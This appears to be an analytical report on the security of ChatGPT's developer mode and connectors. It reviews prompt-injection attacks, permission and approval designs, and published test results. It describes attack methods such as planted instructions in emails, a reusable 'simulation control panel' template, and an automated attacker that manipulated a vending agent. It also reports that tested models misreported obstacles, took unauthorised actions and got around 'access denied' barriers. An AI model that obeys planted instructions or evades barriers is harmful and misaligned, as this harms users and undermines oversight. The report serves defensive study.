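Even this permission could expose private data if people outside the company can view the project list, because a planted instruction could copy the data into one of the list's fields. Approving bulk updates for 30 minutes limits how long an attacker has, but not how many records a bad instruction could change in that time.

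OpenAI had met these requests only partly by late 2026. Its permission levels apply to an account, an app or a connected account, and OpenAI does not describe a setting for a single database. The Notion user may still get prompts even under "Allow low-risk actions", since edits to records can need extra review.

The Cursor editor could ask before every call or permanently allow a tool. *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools* requested a third option, approval that lasts for one chat, which ChatGPT's developer mode already offered at launch. Per-chat approval spares users repeated clicks during a long task, but it does little for people who start many short conversations.

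Other proposals set limits for the whole conversation instead of for each tool. The "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison wrote about in November 2025, covers three abilities: processing untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three in one session must have human approval or another reliable check. Under this rule, ChatGPT could update a private Notion list without prompts as long as no outsider's text entered the conversation. The calendar request would need supervision because it combines strangers' invitations with an inbox and an email tool. People who mainly use ChatGPT for email would gain little, since their work usually combines all three abilities.

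Tim Kellogg's "MCP Colors", which Willison also described that month, marks tools red if they expose the model to untrusted instructions and blue if they can take critical actions. The agent then avoids mixing the two colours. Kellogg labelled about 200 tools with the help of a language model. Because the user assigns the labels, they don't have to trust a server's description of itself, but a wrong label could still let a dangerous combination through.

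A program could also review actions in the user's place. Anthropic made such a system, called auto mode, the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Willison accepted that it was better than constant human approval, but he was not convinced that it could stop every planted instruction. His example was a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to run an ordinary-looking setup command that steals data. He still preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm if an attacker gained control.

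## What the evidence shows on the disputed points

OpenAI's newer models resist planted instructions far better than its 2025 models did, but some attacks still succeed. There is less evidence on whether people read what they approve, because OpenAI's tests measure how its models behave, not how users do. The main results come from tests of models on their own or of other products, so they apply only indirectly to developer mode with a custom server.

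### Can the model resist planted instructions?

Two months before developer mode, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and read from connectors on a user's behalf. OpenAI tested it against planted instructions and published the results in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025):

- In a text-based browser, it disregarded 99.5% of attacks on artificial test pages.
- In a visual browser, it disregarded 95% of attacks based on scenarios that testers had found.
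- It resisted 78% of attempts to steal data that was already in the conversation.
- It resisted 67% of attacks in which it first had to go and fetch the private data.

The last test most closely resembles the calendar-invitation attack, and about one in three attacks succeeded. An older OpenAI agent, Operator o3, did better, resisting 75% of attacks. OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the monitors and filters that also protected the product.

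A later test is closer to developer mode because it plants the instructions in a connector's output. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1 Thinking, a model from late 2025, scored 0.649 out of 1 against known attacks of this kind, while GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.971 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000. Sol scored lower, at 0.910, against stronger attacks on search and function calls.

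OpenAI also trained a model to invent new attacks, because a perfect score against known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how this model practised against a group of defending models. The attacker received a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders received one for resisting and finishing their original task. GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios copied from a public competition and succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers.

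OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and then measured how often GPT-Red still succeeded. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or a developer. In an indirect attack, the attacker's instructions arrive in outside material such as an email or a tool's response. Indirect attacks are the main danger for someone using connectors. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones.

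In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported 99.79% resistance to indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But most subscribers don't use Astra in ordinary chats. On 7 October, OpenAI gave paid ChatGPT accounts GPT-6 Sol and free accounts GPT-6 Luna. According to 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80%.

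The table turns these results into attack success rates. The last column is a calculation, not a test result.

| Model | Direct attacks that succeed | Indirect attacks that succeed | Chance of at least one success in 20 independent indirect attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | 0.01% | 2.87% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Luna (October) | 0.21% | 4.20% | 58% |

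If the tests are comparable, paying ChatGPT users gained much less from GPT-6 than the Astra figure suggests. OpenAI had also trained the models against attacks from GPT-Red or related systems, which may inflate their scores even though it measured GPT-Red's success in scenarios kept out of training.

The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. These tried to make the model steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money without permission. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates depend on who attacks and how often they try.

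OpenAI found that GPT-6.2, which it released in November 2026, had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Jailbreaks differ from planted instructions, but this result suggests that users should not assume each release is safer.

### A public competition

Gray Swan also ran the competition that OpenAI copied its scenarios from. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Its co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI institutes.

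Each of the 41 scenarios gave a model a harmless task and one piece of outside text that the participant could write, such as an email or a product review. To win, the participant had to make the model take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios the model's final answer also had to hide what had happened. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the answer.

Of about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded most often, at 4.82%, in scenarios where the model called tools, as it does in developer mode. The rate was 3.13% for models operating a computer screen and 2.51% for coding.

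The participants could see the conversation and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks work.

However, the scoring also missed some failures, because it did not normally count a harmful action if the model's answer revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. The more robust models, including GPT-5, OpenAI's main model when developer mode appeared, did so in between 1% and 3% of attempts. The failures that a model discloses also matter to users, since telling a user that ChatGPT has deleted a record does not restore it.

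Successful attacks were often reusable. Those that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. One template, which told the model it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one model and then try it on ChatGPT.

### What repeated attempts add up to

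A low success rate can still matter if an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 20 indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol:

```
1 − (1 − 0.0377)^20 = 1 − 0.9623^20 ≈ 0.54
```

The 54% figure assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't forecast a real user's risk. Attempts on the same task are rarely independent, because some tasks are easy to attack and others nearly impossible. In the extreme case, attacks would always succeed on 3.77% of tasks and never on the rest, so twenty attempts on a randomly chosen task would have the same 3.77% chance of success as one.

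The formula overestimated how often repeated attacks would succeed against one of Anthropic's models. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that a single attack on the model succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At that rate, the formula predicts an 86% chance of success after ten attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. However, an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

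The calculation also leaves out how often attacks happen. A user who connects only a private database may never encounter one, while a support team that reads messages from strangers all day is more exposed. GPT-Red is also an unusually strong attacker that OpenAI does not release. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in live use. In developer mode, the user would normally still have to approve a write even if an attack deceived the model.

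But even Astra's rate could be worthwhile for an attacker with many targets. If 0.21% of attacks worked in practice, an attacker who sent the same email to 100,000 people whose assistants read it could expect about 210 successes.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

OpenAI does not rely only on the model to resist prompt injection. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks con artists play on people, and that a system should limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

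Its example is an email, reported by security researchers in 2025, that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. The email claimed that the reader's assistant had full authority to retrieve employee profiles, and it asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a new employee process. That rate applies to one attack paired with a request that suited it, so it does not contradict the much lower averages.

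A filter would have trouble catching this email because nothing in it looks like code or an obvious command. OpenAI compares catching such emails to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to check it.

OpenAI wants to limit AI agents in the way companies limit customer service staff. A company that lets its staff give refunds expects some customers to deceive them, so it uses software to cap the refunds. One of OpenAI's own limits, Safe Url, checks whether a web request would send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. This is close to Willison's preference for closing the route by which data leaves. However, OpenAI describes Safe Url for web links and searches, and does not mention the inputs that ChatGPT sends to a custom server.

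A limit also has to be tight enough. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the minimum the system allowed, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. A company that connects ChatGPT to a payment service would need to set its refund cap for the worst case.

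### Do people review what they approve?

A confirmation prompt stops an attack only if the user notices that something is wrong, and a skilled attacker can make that difficult. In the competition, the harmful action always resembled the task the user had requested. In one scenario, the user asks the model to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

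Marking an email as read is a write action, so ChatGPT would ask by default. With a made-up tool name and number, the call might look like this:

```
{"name": "mark_as_read", "arguments": {"emailId": "18c2f7"}}
```

The user would have to know which email the number refers to, so even someone who reads every prompt could approve this call without enough information to judge it. Decision fatigue, the critics' main explanation for careless approval, is therefore only part of the problem.

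The final answer may not reveal the mistake either. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its answer also met the test's criteria for hiding it about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues add that records of tool calls are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively in practice. This is their judgement, because they did not test users. It also applies better to a long history of calls than to a prompt that shows one call before it runs.

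A good test of whether users read the approval prompts would mix a few harmful calls with routine ones and count how many of the harmful calls users refuse. The approval rate alone would not show this, because a careful user who receives 100 prompts for actions they wanted will approve all 100, and so will a user who reads none of them.

Results from coding assistants would only partly apply to ChatGPT. Repetition probably dulls attention similarly in both. But a programmer who approves a command can often tell what it will do, while an office worker may not understand the inputs to a payroll tool.

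OpenAI has tried to keep users attentive in at least one product, ChatGPT agent. When the agent used its visual browser on a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, "Watch Mode" paused the work if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This required the user to be present but could not verify that they were reading.

### What goes wrong without an attacker

No attacker was involved when the forum user saw ChatGPT invent a Jira summary from correct data. The anecdote shows a gap in the confirmation system, since reading Jira changes nothing and needs no approval. If the user had then asked ChatGPT to close the tickets that the false summary described as finished, the confirmation prompt would have shown a correctly written request based on false information.

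OpenAI's later tests suggest that false reports have become less common but have not disappeared. In one test, OpenAI gave models a task that required web search when the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that the later GPT-6.2 was somewhat more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

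Models also take actions that nobody asked for. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplace software for email, messaging, sales and project management. It made the instructions ambiguous and the files easy to confuse, although every task had a safe solution. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions telling the model when to stop and ask the user. These are the shares of unwanted outcomes:

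| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

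The instruction to ask helped GPT-5.6 Sol a lot, especially with transactions. It helped less with data leaks, and it did not reduce Astra's leak rate at all. This fits the weakness in ChatGPT's default rule, which lets a read action send out personal data without a confirmation prompt. Astra without the instruction also did better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol with it, so in these tests using a more careful model helped more than adding the instruction. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke failures, so failure rates in ordinary use should be lower.

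After a refusal, a model may try another way to get the same result. In another test, the model met a barrier such as an "access denied" error. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards. Still, a connected server with 70 tools may offer several ways to do the same thing, so a user who refuses one call has reason to check the next one as well.

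### A model that asks and software that asks

ChatGPT agent was trained to ask before it made a purchase or sent an email. In the 2025 tests, it asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate, because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. For the most serious actions, it asked 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes messages and 100% of the time before making financial transactions or changing who could edit a file.

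These figures do not apply to developer mode, where the confirmation prompt appears to come from ChatGPT's software rather than the model. Under the 2025 default, the software holds a write for confirmation even if the model classifies the action as unimportant. When confirmation is left to the model, the model can fail to request it. An attacker who gets the model to treat a payment as routine may also get it to skip confirmation.

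A fixed software rule cannot distinguish a trivial change from a serious one, so it interrupts the user for a new "Status" field in Notion just as it does for a refund. The heaviest users complain about these interruptions. A trained model could ask for confirmation only for the refund. OpenAI's newer "Allow low-risk actions" setting is meant to do this, but the user's protection then depends on ChatGPT judging the risk correctly.
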